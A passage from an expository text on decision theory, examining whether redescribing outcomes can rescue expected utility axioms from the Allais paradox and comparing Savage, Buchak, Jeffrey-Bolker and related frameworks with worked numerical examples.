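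Experiences can still be part of the domain. Nadia may mind a year of bookkeeping because it is dull, and she may also care about her friend's welfare whether or not she hears of it. An outcome can record both the dullness and her friend's welfare. If it records experiences, the modeller has to say whether it means the year as she lives it or as she later remembers it.

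## Adding reasons to the outcome when choices break expected utility

A modeller can explain some choices that make little sense in terms of money alone by including feelings or a friend's welfare in the outcomes. The modeller can also add such details after someone's choices have broken an axiom. Much of the argument over whether that is legitimate concerns two choices that Maurice Allais published in 1953, with prizes in millions of French francs.

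In the first choice, a person can take 100 million for certain or a gamble with a 10% chance of 500 million, an 89% chance of 100 million and a 1% chance of nothing. In the second, she can take an 11% chance of 100 million or a 10% chance of 500 million, and otherwise gets nothing. People usually choose the certain 100 million in the first case and the 10% chance of 500 million in the second. Both choices are understandable, because in the first case she could lose a fortune she was sure of, while in the second she will probably get nothing either way, so she may as well try for the larger prize.

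No utility function over money fits both answers. Preferring the certain 100 million means that

u(100) > 0.10u(500) + 0.89u(100) + 0.01u(0)

and taking 0.89u(100) from each side leaves

0.11u(100) > 0.10u(500) + 0.01u(0)

Preferring the 10% chance of 500 million means that

0.10u(500) + 0.90u(0) > 0.11u(100) + 0.89u(0)

and taking 0.89u(0) from each side leaves

0.10u(500) + 0.01u(0) > 0.11u(100)

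which is the exact opposite. The derivation works for any function u, however sharply it bends, and whether it measures total wealth or gains. All it needs is that "nothing" has the same utility in both choices.

The conflict with independence is easier to see if a single ball from an urn of 100 settles every gamble.

| Option | Balls 1–10 | Ball 11 | Balls 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First choice: 100 for certain | 100 | 100 | 100 |
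| First choice: the gamble | 500 | 0 | 100 |
| Second choice: 11% chance of 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Second choice: 10% chance of 500 | 500 | 0 | 0 |

Within each choice, balls 12 to 100 pay the same whichever option she takes, and the two choices are identical on balls 1 to 11. Under the sure-thing principle, Savage's counterpart of independence, she should ignore any state in which both options have the same consequence. If she does, she must either play safe both times or try for the 500 million both times. Savage gave the usual answers when he first saw the problem. After laying out the prizes in a table like this one, he reversed his second answer and decided he had corrected an error.

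Allais thought there was no error to correct. As Baccelli and Mongin (2021) explain in *Can Redescriptions of Outcomes Salvage the Axioms of Decision Theory?*, he argued that a 1% chance of nothing affects a person differently when it stands alone than when it is added to an 89% chance of nothing. On this view, balls 12 to 100 do matter, because they change what it is like to draw ball 11. Mongin (2019) shows that Allais intended the problem as an argument about what a reasonable person may choose. Decision theorists began to use it mainly as experimental evidence against independence only in the late 1970s.

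### How often people give the usual answers

The Allais paradox is weaker experimental evidence than its fame suggests. Blavatskyy, Ortmann and Panchenko (2022), in *On the Experimental Robustness of the Allais Paradox*, pooled 81 experiments from 29 studies and called the pattern fragile.

Huge imaginary prizes tend to produce this pattern. When the economist John Conlisk used prizes of up to $5 million in 1989, 44% of participants gave the usual answers. Another 7% broke the axiom in the opposite direction, taking the gamble first and then the 11% chance of the smaller prize. But when he presented the same gambles as draws in several stages, only 11% gave the usual answers and 17% gave the opposite ones. Small prizes also weaken the pattern. In a 2012 study by Steffen Huck and Wieland Müller, 92% of students who played for real prizes of up to about $28 chose consistently with expected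 utility.

The probabilities also affect people's choices. Allais's first gamble moves 11 percentage points of probability away from the 100 million, ten to the best prize and only one to winning nothing. When Aurélien Baillon and colleagues split the probability almost evenly in one version of a 2016 experiment, 3% of participants gave the usual answers and 56% gave the opposite ones. Across all the experiments with imaginary prizes, Blavatskyy and colleagues found the usual pattern about three times as often as the opposite one. With real money the opposite pattern was slightly more common, but those experiments also tended to have smaller prizes and more even splits, so payment may not fully explain the difference.

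All this counts against treating the usual answers as a law of human behaviour, so someone modelling Nadia can't assume she would give them. It matters much less to Allais's question, because one person with a good defence of those answers would be enough to challenge the axiom.

A dislike of receiving nothing may explain why some people's choices break expected utility. In laboratory experiments, Stecher and two co-authors (2020) found that this dislike is common, and found little sign that certainty itself attracts people. Setting u(0) very low can't capture the dislike, because the derivation above holds for every value of u(0). Either receiving nothing must be worse in the first choice than in the second, or its probability must count for more there.

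### Splitting "nothing" in two

Redescription splits the outcome "nothing" into two, "nothing" and "nothing, after refusing a certain fortune", to capture the idea that "nothing" is worse in the first choice.

Let u(0) = 0, u(100) = 1 and u(500) = 2, so that the person is indifferent between a 10% chance of 500 million and a 20% chance of 100 million. If getting nothing always has a utility of 0, she should try for the 500 million in both choices. The gamble in the first choice has an expected utility of 1.09, against 1 for the certain 100 million, and in the second choice the 10% chance has 0.20, against 0.11 for the 11% chance. But suppose "nothing, after refusing a certain fortune" has a utility of −10. The gamble in the first choice then falls to 0.20 + 0.89 − 0.10 = 0.99, just below the certain 100 million. The second choice doesn't change, because nobody in it has refused a certain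 fortune. The usual answers, the certain 100 million in the first choice and the 10% chance of 500 million in the second, now both maximise expected utility.

However, a value of −10 is hard to believe for a passing regret. She would still take the gamble at any value above −9, so the difference between the two kinds of nothing has to be more than nine times the difference between nothing and 100 million francs. For someone who values 500 million at only 1.2, that difference only has to exceed 1. Whether regret is a believable explanation therefore depends on how much more the person values the larger prize, which a modeller can find out from other gambles.

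The added detail can be a fact about the choice rather than a feeling. In the textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz imagines someone facing Allais's choices near the end of her life. The draw will take place after her death, and the money will go to her children, who will never hear how it came about. Nobody will feel regret or frustration, yet she may still prefer the predictable option. Schwarz would then describe the outcome as getting nothing and having run an avoidable risk.

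The same repair works in cases without risk. In an example from the economist Amartya Sen, a guest who gets to choose first from a small, a medium and a large slice of cake takes the medium one. When the plate holds only the small and medium slices, she takes the small one. Her first choice ranks medium above small and her second reverses that order, so no ranking of the slices by size alone can produce both. Her choices violate the contraction property, which says that an option someone picks from a menu should still be their pick from any smaller menu that contains it. This condition is more basic than transitivity, because without it there may be no ranking to be transitive.

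Her behaviour makes sense because she is being polite and takes the second-largest slice each time. If the outcomes are defined as "the largest slice on the plate", "the next-to-largest" and so on, her ranking is consistent. In another of Sen's examples, someone would accept an acquaintance's invitation to tea, but would stay away if the acquaintance offered a choice of tea or cocaine. Here the menu matters because it gives information about the host.

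Broome's example is a man called Maurice, whose three preferences form a circle. He prefers staying home to going to Rome, and Rome to mountaineering. But he prefers mountaineering to staying home, because turning down the mountains to stay home would make him look like a coward. *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory* (Mamou, 2018) formally sets out the repair, which splits "staying home" into two outcomes, "staying home when he could have gone to Rome" and "staying home when he could have gone mountaineering". Maurice ranks the first of these highest, then Rome, then mountaineering, then the second, so his preferences no longer form a circle.

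### If any choice can be made to fit

These repairs are suspiciously easy. If Nadia sold her stake for $40,000 on Monday and refused the same offer on Tuesday, a modeller could treat "$40,000 on a Monday" and "$40,000 on a Tuesday" as different outcomes and call her consistent. The statistician Howard Raiffa described the regret repair in 1968 without endorsing it, and complained that "no longer is zero the same as zero". In 1975 Amos Tversky warned that, without limits on how theorists interpret consequences, expected utility theory becomes empty both as a description of choice and as a guide to it.

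The loss of guidance is the more serious loss for someone who wants advice. Redescription blocks the money pump, the trading argument against circular preferences. Someone with such preferences can say that getting option A back after three trades is a different outcome from having kept A. If such distinctions are always available, no sequence of trades can show that she has made a mistake.

Many philosophers follow David Hume in thinking that no preference is irrational in itself. Broome's chapter *Can a Humean be moderate?* (1993) distinguishes extreme Humeans, who accept no further limits on preferences, from moderate ones, who add that some combinations of preferences are irrational. According to Mamou, Broome argues that the moderate position is unsustainable. If Maurice may distinguish outcomes however he likes, transitivity never rules out any set of choices he could actually make.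 The moderate Humean can prevent this only by denying that some distinctions justify a preference, which amounts to calling some individual preferences irrational.

Broome accepts that consequence but proposes a limit on how outcomes are distinguished. A modeller should separate two outcomes when the difference between them could justify a preference, and merge them otherwise. Maurice's evening at home can count as two outcomes if it is rational for him to mind looking like a coward. If it isn't, the two evenings are the same outcome and his preferences really are circular. Broome also considers an alternative rule that lets the modeller draw any distinction but requires a person to be indifferent between outcomes when nothing justifies a preference.

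Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, proposes a closely related rule, under which two outcomes count as the same if and only if rationality requires indifference between getting one for certain and getting the other for certain. The rule is meant to stop people from escaping the money pump by redescribing the outcomes. Someone who ends up with A minus a fee might claim to mind "A minus a fee, when I could have kept A for free" more than plain "A minus a fee". Gustafsson argues that it is irrational to distinguish the two, so they count as one outcome and the pump still works.

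The two rules often agree, since a preference is usually permissible when nothing requires indifference. But Broome's rule splits an outcome only once someone shows that a feature justifies a preference, whereas Gustafsson's rule keeps outcomes separate until someone shows that indifference is required. Suppose a person slightly prefers winning on an even-numbered ball. That taste is hard to justify, so Broome's rule probably treats wins on even and odd balls as the same outcome. Gustafsson's rule may keep them separate, because it is just as hard to show that the taste is forbidden.

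Both rules need further argument to settle Allais's problem. Broome's depends on whether it is reasonable to mind having refused a certain fortune. Under Gustafsson's, "nothing, when I could have had 100 million" looks similar to "A minus a fee, when I could have kept A for free". Anyone who distinguishes the first from plain "nothing" but refuses to distinguish the second from plain "A minus a fee" needs a reason. The most likely one is that getting nothing after refusing 100 million includes an unpleasant feeling that simply getting nothing lacks.

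The philosopher James Dreier pointed out that an unusual preference could make sense of someone's choices even if the person doesn't have that preference. Perhaps Maurice never noticed that his choices formed a circle. Dreier would therefore ask him whether he cares about the comparison with the mountains. Baccelli and Mongin think a rule that relies on the person's actual preferences is the best of the proposed limits, but doubt that it would help much in Allais's case. A person can easily say that she would have regretted the gamble, but she is much less likely to give a useful answer when asked whether she regards the two zeros on ball 11 as separate outcomes.

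Mamou shows why a modeller can't tell from the choices alone which outcome to split. Mauricette makes the same three choices as Maurice. She prefers the mountains to staying home because she loves skiing, and Rome to the mountains because she loves the city. But going to Rome when she could have stayed home makes her homesick, so she chooses home over Rome. In her case, "going to Rome" needs two versions. Splitting "staying home" instead, as with Maurice, would fit all three choices but misrepresent what she cares about.

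### Regret and disappointment worked out in full

Baccelli and Mongin object that the regret explanation covers only one cell of the table, and no rule about splitting outcomes can answer this objection. If the person takes the certain 100 million and ball 7 comes up, she has missed 500 million and presumably regrets that too. They therefore ask what happens when a modeller applies regret to every cell.

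One precise version is the minimax-regret rule. Her regret for each ball is the utility of the best she could have got from that ball minus the utility of what she got. She chooses the option whose largest possible regret is smallest. In the first choice, taking the 100 million risks a regret of u(500) − u(100) on balls 1 to 10, and taking the gamble risks a regret of u(100) − u(0) on ball 11. If the first 100 million matters more to her than the next 400 million, she takes the 100 million.

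In the second choice the regrets are the same, because balls 12 to 100 pay nothing either way and so add no regret. She must therefore prefer the 11% chance of 100 million, which means regret doesn't produce the usual answers here. More refined regret theories that compare options ball by ball don't either. The economists Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden derived the usual answers from regret, but only by assuming that a separate draw settles each option.

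Disappointment depends instead on how the prize compares with what the same gamble might have paid on other balls. In a simple version of a theory by the decision theorist David Bell, a person who wins less than the gamble's average payout suffers a penalty that grows with the shortfall. The gamble in Allais's first choice pays 139 million on average, so someone who draws ball 11 falls 139 million short. The 10% chance of 500 million pays 50 million on average, so its losers fall only 50 million short. Winning nothing is therefore a different outcome in each gamble, as the original story required.

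Baccelli and Mongin then judge each option by its worst case and report that this gives the usual answers, but it doesn't in the second choice. Someone who loses with the 11% chance of 100 million falls only 11 million short, so a worst-case rule favours that option over the usual answer, the 10% chance of 500 million. Averaging over all the cases gives the usual answer in both choices. With utilities of 0, 1 and 2 as before, and a penalty of 0.02 times the square root of the shortfall in millions, the certain 100 million scores 1 and the gamble 0.976, while the 10% chance of 500 million scores 0.073 and the 11% chance of 100 million scores 0.051.

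But this explanation differs from the original one, which centered on the unlucky person who draws ball 11. That person adds little to the gamble's total penalty in the first choice. About 98% of the penalty comes from people who win 100 million and are disappointed because the average was 139 million.

Baccelli and Mongin therefore argue that the redescription, once it is worked out properly, can't both satisfy the sure-thing principle and produce the usual answers, as its defenders want. Regret theory satisfies the principle but fails to produce those answers. Disappointment theory produces them by comparing the results of drawing different balls, which the principle rules out.

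Part of the dilemma is unavoidable. The usual answers break the sure-thing principle when outcomes are described as sums of money, so any theory that produces those answers must also break it under that description. A defender of redescription can reply that the principle applies to richer outcomes, such as "nothing, 139 million short of the average", and that averaging over those outcomes is still expected utility. But the axioms then also cover gambles that nobody could offer, such as one that pays "nothing, 139 million short of the average" for certain. Baccelli and Mongin also object that an axiom kept in this way is only consistent with Allais's answers, when they would like it to imply them, given the person's other preferences.

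### Whether money was ever the right description

In *Baccelli and Mongin (and others) on redescribing the outcomes*, Schwarz denies that "redescription" means tampering with a description that was correct to begin with, though the word suggests it. People care about politeness, safety, fairness and excitement as well as goods, so there is no obvious reason to think that a sum of money was ever an adequate account of what happens to someone who draws ball 11.

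Schwarz thinks the disagreement is largely verbal. Economists want to derive regularities such as the law of demand, and they can do so if people maximise the expectation of a utility function over material goods, regardless of how people got the goods. The finding that people also care about other things is therefore a real discovery for economists. Philosophers mostly want a general account of how to act on one's goals and beliefs, whatever those goals are. Their utility function represents everything a person ultimately cares about, so a mother who tosses a coin to decide which child gets a treat, because that is fair, would be a counterexample only if the outcomes left fairness out.

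Schwarz therefore rejects both Broome's limit and Gustafsson's. Someone might prefer x to y although rationality requires indifference, pick x whenever she can, and be willing to pay for it. If the modeller has to treat x and y as the same outcome, paying for x counts as a failure to maximise expected utility. Schwarz thinks it is more accurate to say that her choice serves her desire but the desire is irrational.

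In response to the charge that expected utility theory is empty, Schwarz concedes that any behaviour can maximise expected utility, since someone might want only to behave that way. But many respectable scientific theories also make no predictions without background assumptions. Observers of a world chess tournament can safely assume that the players want to win and know where the pieces are, and under those assumptions expected utility theory rules out some moves.

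Schwarz is right that money has no special status, and even "money" can mean several things, such as total wealth or gains. But on his view, we need evidence about what someone wants, and it can't come from the choice we are trying to explain. Other choices can often provide it. If Maurice fears looking like a coward, he should be happy to stay home when nobody else will ever know about the mountaineering trip. If Sen's guest is being polite, she should take the largest slice when she is alone with the cake. A modeller who correctly predicts these choices has learned something about the person. We can't make such a prediction from "$40,000 on a Monday" until someone explains what is special about Mondays.

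### Keeping the outcomes and changing the rule

The philosopher Lara Buchak instead leaves the outcomes in Allais's problem as sums of money and drops the rule that a gamble's value is the probability-weighted average of its outcomes' utilities. In her theory, which *Revisiting Risk and Rationality* defends against two critics, a person's preferences depend on her utilities, her probabilities and her attitude to risk, which determines how much weight she gives to the better and worse possibilities of a gamble.

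To apply the theory, put the outcomes in order from worst to best. Start with the utility of the worst, which she is sure to reach. Then add each improvement in turn, multiplied by a function r of the probability of getting at least that much:

REU = u(x₁) + r(P₂)(u(x₂) − u(x₁)) + r(P₃)(u(x₃) − u(x₂)) + …

Here P₂ is the probability of getting x₂ or better, P₃ the probability of getting x₃ or better, and so on. REU stands for risk-weighted expected utility. If r(p) = p, the formula reduces to ordinary expected utility. If r(p) = p², a 1/2 chance of an improvement gets a weight of only 1/4, so the person is cautious even if each extra franc is worth as much to her as the last.

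With r(p) = p² and utilities of 0, 1 and 2 for nothing, 100 million and 500 million, Allais's options come out as follows:

- The certain 100 million has a value of 1.
- The gamble gives her a 99% chance of at least 100 million and a 10% chance of 500 million, so its value is 0.99² × 1 + 0.10² × 1 = 0.9901.
- The 11% chance of 100 million has a value of 0.11² × 1 = 0.0121.
- The 10% chance of 500 million has a value of 0.10² × 2 = 0.02.

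She takes the certain 100 million in the first choice and the 10% chance of 500 million in the second, and "nothing" has the same utility in both. She does so because raising the chance of at least 100 million from 99% to 100% adds 0.0199 to its weight, while raising it from 10% to 11% adds only 0.0021. Under expected utility, the two increases would have to count equally.

Prospect theory's decision weights can have a similar effect, but Buchak treats gains and losses the same way and offers the rule as a standard of rationality. The philosopher Rachael Briggs points out that, under Buchak's rule, part of a gamble has no fixed value that someone can work out once and reuse, because its weight depends on the gamble's other possible outcomes. Buchak accepts that this makes some ordinary decisions harder.

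Richard Pettigrew objects to the rule itself. If the value a person gives an option is her estimate of the utility it will bring, she should want her estimates to be accurate. Buchak illustrates the objection with a coin toss. A bet on heads pays 100 units of utility if the coin lands heads and nothing otherwise, and a bet on tails does the reverse. Expected utility values each bet at 50, while the risk-weighted rule with r(p) = p² values each at 25. Whichever way the coin lands, the squared errors add up to 2,500 + 2,500 = 5,000 for the expected utility estimates and 5,625 + 625 = 6,250 for the risk-weighted ones, so the risk-weighted estimates are less accurate overall.

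Buchak replies that this is a fact about a set of estimates and doesn't mean that the person will choose an option that leaves her worse off however the coin lands. The result also depends on squaring the errors, which penalises one large error more than two medium ones. If the errors are added without squaring, each pair is out by a total of 100 and neither is more accurate.

But Pettigrew doesn't want to call Buchak's cautious people irrational. The post *Buchak on risk and rationality III* shows how they can still be described as expected utility maximisers, by assigning utilities to pairs of an outcome and the act that led to it. The utility of each pair is the utility of getting the outcome for certain, multiplied by a factor that depends on r and on the outcome's place in the gamble. For the gamble in Allais's first choice, the factors are 1.99 for nothing, 1.09 for 100 million and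 0.1 for 500 million. The new utilities are 0, 1.09 and 0.2, and averaging them with the true probabilities gives 0.89 × 1.09 + 0.10 × 0.2 = 0.99, the same value as before.

This again redescribes outcomes, but by a strict formula. Buchak objected that if every outcome belongs to only one act, it appears in only one calculation, and then almost any utilities and probabilities will fit the person's preferences. Pettigrew avoids this by tying the utility of each pair of an outcome and an act to the utility of getting that outcome for certain. Buchak also thinks that decision theory should keep means and ends separate, and these pairs combine them. Pettigrew answers that people reasonably care how things come about. Someone may think it worse to kill a prisoner herself than for a firing squad to kill the same prisoner, and a cautious person may likewise care how sure she was of getting what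 she got.

Buchak grants that Pettigrew has found a consistent way to redescribe the outcomes, which she had doubted was possible. But she objects that the new utilities don't correspond to anything the person values. In the figures above, getting 500 million from the gamble has a utility of 0.2 and getting 100 million from it has a utility of 1.09, although the person would much rather have 500 million.

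Worse, the order of the figures depends on an arbitrary choice of scale. Subtracting 2 from all the original utilities changes none of her preferences and gives −2, −1 and 0 for the three sums. Multiplying these by the same factors gives −3.98, −1.09 and 0, so 500 million from the gamble now ranks above 100 million from it. If there is a fact about which of these outcomes she prefers, we can't learn it from Pettigrew's utilities. The two theories predict her choices equally well because they rank every gamble in the same way, but Buchak's version shows more clearly what she wants, since it doesn't change the utility of money and records her caution separately.

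The table shows what each repair does to Allais's four options, using the same utilities for money throughout.

| Option | Utility of money, averaged | "Nothing" split in two | Penalty for disappointment | Risk-weighted, r(p) = p² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 for certain | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The gamble | 1.09 | 0.99 | 0.976 | 0.990 |
| 11% chance of 100 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.051 | 0.012 |
| 10% chance of 500 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.073 | 0.020 |

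The last three columns all give the usual answers, so a modeller needs another choice to tell which repair is right for a particular person. She could be offered either a 98% chance of 100 million, or a gamble with a 10% chance of 500 million, an 87% chance of 100 million and a 3% chance of nothing. Neither option guarantees a fortune, so if she minds only refusing a certain one, she should take the gamble, which scores 1.07 against 0.98. With r(p) = p², she should take the 98% chance, which scores 0.960 against 0.951. If she takes the 98% chance, a defender of the split could add a third kind of nothing, "nothing, after refusing a nearly certain fortune", but would then have to say how nearly certain the fortune must be.

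## Checking that every required gamble makes sense

Splitting "nothing" in two made the usual answers to Allais's problem consistent with expected utility theory, but it also created gambles that nobody could offer. On the scale from that example, plain "nothing" has a utility of 0, 100 million francs has 1, 500 million has 2, and "nothing, after refusing a certain fortune" has −10. By von Neumann and Morgenstern's method, the −10 means that the person is indifferent between nothing for certain and a gamble with a 5/6 chance of 500 million and a 1/6 chance of "nothing, after refusing a certain fortune". But in a choice between those two options, she has no fortune to refuse. If she is also offered 100 million for certain, taking nothing means refusing a fortune too, so plain "nothing" is no longer available. The theorem still requires her to rank the two options, even though she could never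 be offered a choice between them.

### The rectangular field

Savage's theory has the same difficulty, and a table of states and outcomes shows where it arises. Suppose the person faces the first of Allais's choices if a coin lands heads and the second if it lands tails. The table covers the two states in which ball 11 comes up.

| Outcome | Heads, ball 11 | Tails, ball 11 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 million | Possible: she took the certain 100 million | Possible: she took the 11% chance |
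| Nothing | **Impossible**: she could have had a certain fortune | Possible: she took the 10% chance of 500 million |
| Nothing, after refusing a certain fortune | Possible: she took the gamble | **Impossible**: nobody offered her a certain fortune |

An act assigns one outcome to each column, so there are nine acts. Four make sense, and they match her four possible plans, since she can plan to play safe or take the risk after heads, and likewise after tails. The other five contain an impossible cell. Savage's theory requires her to rank all nine, because her preferences must cover every function from states to outcomes. Broome calls this requirement the rectangular field assumption, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes.

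The problem grows quickly. The coin and all three groups of balls together give six states. If the outcomes are 500 million, 100 million and a single kind of nothing, there are 3⁶ = 729 acts, and none contradicts itself. Splitting "nothing" into two kinds raises the total to 4⁶ = 4,096, but still only 729 make sense.

Savage's other axioms require outcomes to be described in detail, and this has the same effect. Once "I drink lemonade in hot weather" is an outcome, the theory includes an act that leads to it when the weather is cold.

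### What constant acts do in the proof

A constant act gives the same consequence in every state. *Qualitative Decision Theory with Sugeno Integrals* (2013) explains that Savage uses constant acts to find out how a person ranks consequences, and acts with two possible consequences to find out which events they think are more likely. In the table, only 100 million has a constant act that makes sense. Phenomenological Reviews calls the assumption that every consequence has a constant act "highly counterintuitive".

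Without comparisons across states, a person's preferences may not reveal her probabilities. Suppose every outcome mentions the weather, and she thinks hot and cold weather equally likely. Her choices between sensible acts depend on ½ × (utility if hot) + ½ × (utility if cold). If we double the utility of every hot-weather outcome and lower the probability of hot weather to 1/3, the weight on hot weather becomes 1/3 × 2 = 2/3 and the weight on cold weather becomes 2/3. The weights are still equal, so she ranks every sensible act as before. Only her preferences about acts that put a hot-weather outcome in a cold state could distinguish the two descriptions.

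The Allais table is less troublesome because money prizes make sense in both columns. If the step from 100 million to 500 million matters as much to her after heads as after tails, her bets with those prizes determine the probabilities she assigns to heads and tails. The modeller can then work out the utility of "nothing, after refusing a certain fortune" from choices she could really face. Splitting outcomes causes more trouble when it leaves no prize that could occur in every state.

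Savage thought a rational person could compare any two hypothetical decisions. *A Savage-Like Axiomatization for Nonstandard Expected Utility* (2017) defends this assumption by arguing that adding options need not change her preferences among the original ones. That is a fair defence when an act is merely unavailable. The cook, for example, can imagine a six-egg omelet appearing by magic even though the sixth egg is rotten. But what the person in Allais's problem should imagine when someone asks her to refuse an offer that nobody made is much less clear.

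Leaving out the nonsensical acts requires a different proof. *Subjective Expected Utility and Psychological Gambles* (2023) notes that Savage's proof first establishes expected utility for all acts with finitely many consequences, which is impossible when some of those acts are missing. The modeller also can't derive the utilities of outcomes from the constant acts. The paper instead assumes a utility function over outcomes, so it is little help to someone trying to discover one.

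### Averaging over the ways something could be true

The main escape is the theory of Jeffrey and Bolker, in which preferences attach to propositions. If A and B can't both be true, the desirability of "A or B" is

Des(A or B) = [P(A)Des(A) + P(B)Des(B)] / [P(A) + P(B)]

Suppose that, before the coin toss, the person thinks she is equally likely to take either option in each of Allais's choices. The probability that she faces the first choice, takes the gamble and gets nothing is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.0025. The probability that she faces the second choice and gets nothing is 0.5 × (0.5 × 0.89 + 0.5 × 0.90) = 0.4475. With desirabilities of −10 and 0, the proposition "I end up with nothing" has a desirability of

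(0.0025 × (−10) + 0.4475 × 0) / 0.45 ≈ −0.056

The news that she will end up with nothing is only slightly bad, because she most likely never had a fortune to refuse. If she then learns that the coin landed heads, the desirability drops to −10. She never has to rank the impossible cells, because each way of ending up with nothing keeps its actual probability.

Other theories combine prospects by assigning them new probabilities. *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism* (Broome, 1990) gives the example of a gamble that produces fine weather tomorrow if a coin lands heads. To rank it, a person has to imagine a coin that controls the weather. Jeffrey thought the main advantage of his theory was that it lets people keep their actual beliefs about what causes what.

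Bolker's theorem relies mainly on two axioms, averaging and impartiality. Averaging requires "A or B" to rank between A and B when one is better than the other, and level with both when they are equally good. Impartiality concerns a test of whether two equally good propositions are also equally likely. The modeller joins each to a third proposition that is better or worse, then checks whether the two combinations are equally good. The axiom requires the test to give the same result whichever third proposition the modeller uses. Jeffrey admitted that "the axiom is there because we need it", though Broome thinks the corresponding axiom in Savage's theory is no better justified.

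The averaging rule also gives the same answer however a modeller divides a proposition. Bradley and Stefánsson explain in *Counterfactual Desirability* (2015) that under Savage's theory, a coarse description of a decision can lead to different advice from a detailed one.

Jeffrey's original theory still can't easily represent someone who cares about what might have happened. Bradley and Stefánsson therefore add propositions about unrealised possibilities. In one of their examples, Ann and Bob have equal claims to a single kidney. Many people would rather toss a coin than give it to either patient outright, but if the toss's utility is an average of the utilities of the two outcomes, it can't exceed both. The extended theory can assign a higher desirability to "Ann gets the kidney, and Bob would have got it if the coin had landed the other way" than to Ann's getting it without a coin toss.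 It can represent the usual answers to Allais's problem in a similar way.

### The price of a smaller set of preferences

Jeffrey's theory requires fewer comparisons than Savage's, so we can infer less from them. Suppose Nadia considers two possibilities, that the bakery thrives or that it closes. The same preferences can fit both rows of this table.

| | Probability it thrives | Desirability if it thrives | Probability it closes | Desirability if it closes |
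|---|---|---|---|---|
| First description | 0.4 | 1.5 | 0.6 | −1 |
| Second description | 0.7 | 0.86 | 0.3 | −2 |

In the first row Nadia expects the bakery to close, and in the second she expects it to thrive. Probability times desirability comes to 0.6 for thriving and −0.6 for closing in both. Mongin and Baccelli (2020), in *Expected Utility Theory, Jeffrey's Decision Theory, and the Paradoxes*, state the general rule. If the proposition that is true in every possible world has a desirability of 0, the permitted replacements are

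P′(A) = P(A)[1 + c Des(A)]

Des′(A) = a Des(A) / [1 + c Des(A)]

for any a above zero and any c that keeps 1 + c Des(A) above zero for every proposition. The table uses a = 1 and c = 0.5, so it works as long as nothing in Nadia's ranking has a desirability of −2 or less in the first description.

If desirabilities have no upper or lower limit, c must be 0 and the ambiguity disappears. Mongin and Baccelli find this condition artificial. The philosopher James Joyce instead adds a separate ranking of propositions by how likely the person thinks they are. Mongin and Baccelli object that this gives up the traditional aim of deriving beliefs from preferences alone. That seems a small loss for someone modelling Nadia, because they can ask her how likely she thinks the bakery is to close.

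Mongin and Baccelli also deny that Jeffrey's rule belongs to the same mathematical family as expected utility, and they think treating acts, states and consequences as propositions hides the differences between them. Richard Bradley has tried to recover Savage's formula inside an enriched version of Jeffrey's theory. Mongin and Baccelli reply that the formula needs a single probability function but Bolker's theorem allows many, and that switching between them can change the formula's result. Bradley and Stefánsson, who defend Jeffrey's approach, likewise reserve the name "expected utility" for theories with a condition such as independence or the sure-thing principle.

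A second objection affects the Allais example directly. The averaging axiom excludes any proposition with a probability of zero from the ranking. If A is better than B and B has no chance of being true, the formula gives "A or B" the same desirability as A, but the axiom requires it to be lower. So if the person is certain that she will take the 100 million, "nothing, after refusing a certain fortune" cannot be in her ranking, even though her dislike of that outcome may be the reason she takes the money. A modeller can avoid the problem by assuming that she always gives some small probability to choosing differently.

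The theory can also fail to distinguish what an act causes from what it is only evidence for. In an example Broome discusses, you and your twin must each act nicely or nastily, and you think so alike that you will probably do the same. You get 5 if both are nice and 1 if both are nasty. If only one of you is nasty, that person gets 7 and the other gets 0. With a 90% chance of a match, Jeffrey's formula gives 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 0 = 4.5 for acting nicely and 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 7 = 1.6 for acting nastily. But your choice doesn't influence your twin's, and acting nastily gets you more whatever your twin does. Most people therefore think that someone who cares only about her own payoff shouldn't use the formula to choose. Broome replies that it still correctly measures how good it would be for you if you acted nicely. On this reading, Jeffrey's theory measures how much Nadia would welcome various facts,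 and she may need a different theory to decide what to do.

### Preferences without complete worlds

Jeffrey's approach also lets a person have coherent preferences over events without having a utility for each complete possible world. A complete world settles every question, including ones she has never thought about. Bolker's axioms don't require her to rank such worlds, because they assume every proposition can be divided further.

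This might matter, for example, if the future is endless. Suppose someone gets 10 units of utility if she ever presses a button, no matter when, and −10 if she never does. A utility function over complete histories has to give −10 to the history in which she never presses it, but nobody could identify that history by checking it day by day, because on any given day she might still press the button later.

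She can evaluate her prospects without checking a whole history, because at each step she only updates the probability that she ever presses the button. Suppose she starts with a probability of 1/4 that she presses it on the first day, 1/8 on the second, 1/16 on the third and so on, which leaves 1/2 for never. Her expected utility is 0. After one day without pressing, the probability that she ever will falls to 1/3 and her expected utility to about −3.3. After two days, they fall to 1/5 and −6.

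A defender of ordinary utility functions can answer that the modeller chose an unhelpful list of outcomes. With just two, "she presses it at some point" and "she never does", the utilities are easy to state and the probabilities become the hard part. Those can be hard to calculate in either theory, and the example works smoothly only because its probabilities follow a simple pattern. The example therefore doesn't rule out utilities for complete worlds, but it makes them look unnecessary for people, who can judge "the bakery closes" without first evaluating every possible history of the universe in which it does.

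### Starting from descriptions of actions

In *Language-based Decisions*, Bjorndahl and Halpern (2021) ask where Savage's states and outcomes come from. They start from preferences over actions that people can describe in words. The basic action, do(φ), makes the statement φ true, and people can combine actions with "if … then … else". A policy-maker might compare raising the minimum wage to $15 with doing nothing, or with raising it only if the economy is healthy.

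Such descriptions leave a lot open, such as whether businesses will close. The theorem fills in these details by treating do(φ) as a move to the "closest" state in which φ is true, where the person's own preferences determine which state is closest. If her preferences satisfy four axioms, she chooses as if she had first settled what each action would lead to and then maximised expected utility. She may also rank two equivalent descriptions differently, for example "every citizen must receive at least $15 an hour" and "every business owner must pay at least $15 an hour".

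This approach still includes actions nobody could perform, such as making the weather hot on a cold day. But they are no longer contradictory, because the action changes the weather. The states Bjorndahl and Halpern construct record how things are and how they were before the action, so the utility of a hot day can depend on whether it was cold earlier.

The theorem has two drawbacks for someone modelling a real person. First, the person must have a great many preferences. Ten basic statements give 1,024 complete descriptions of the world, and she must have preferences about making each one true, as well as each of the 523,776 pairs of the form "this one or that one". Second, the proof works with almost any probabilities for the starting states, because the utilities can be adjusted to fit, much as in the weather example. The resulting model can therefore reproduce the person's choices without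 showing what she believes.

### Before adding a detail

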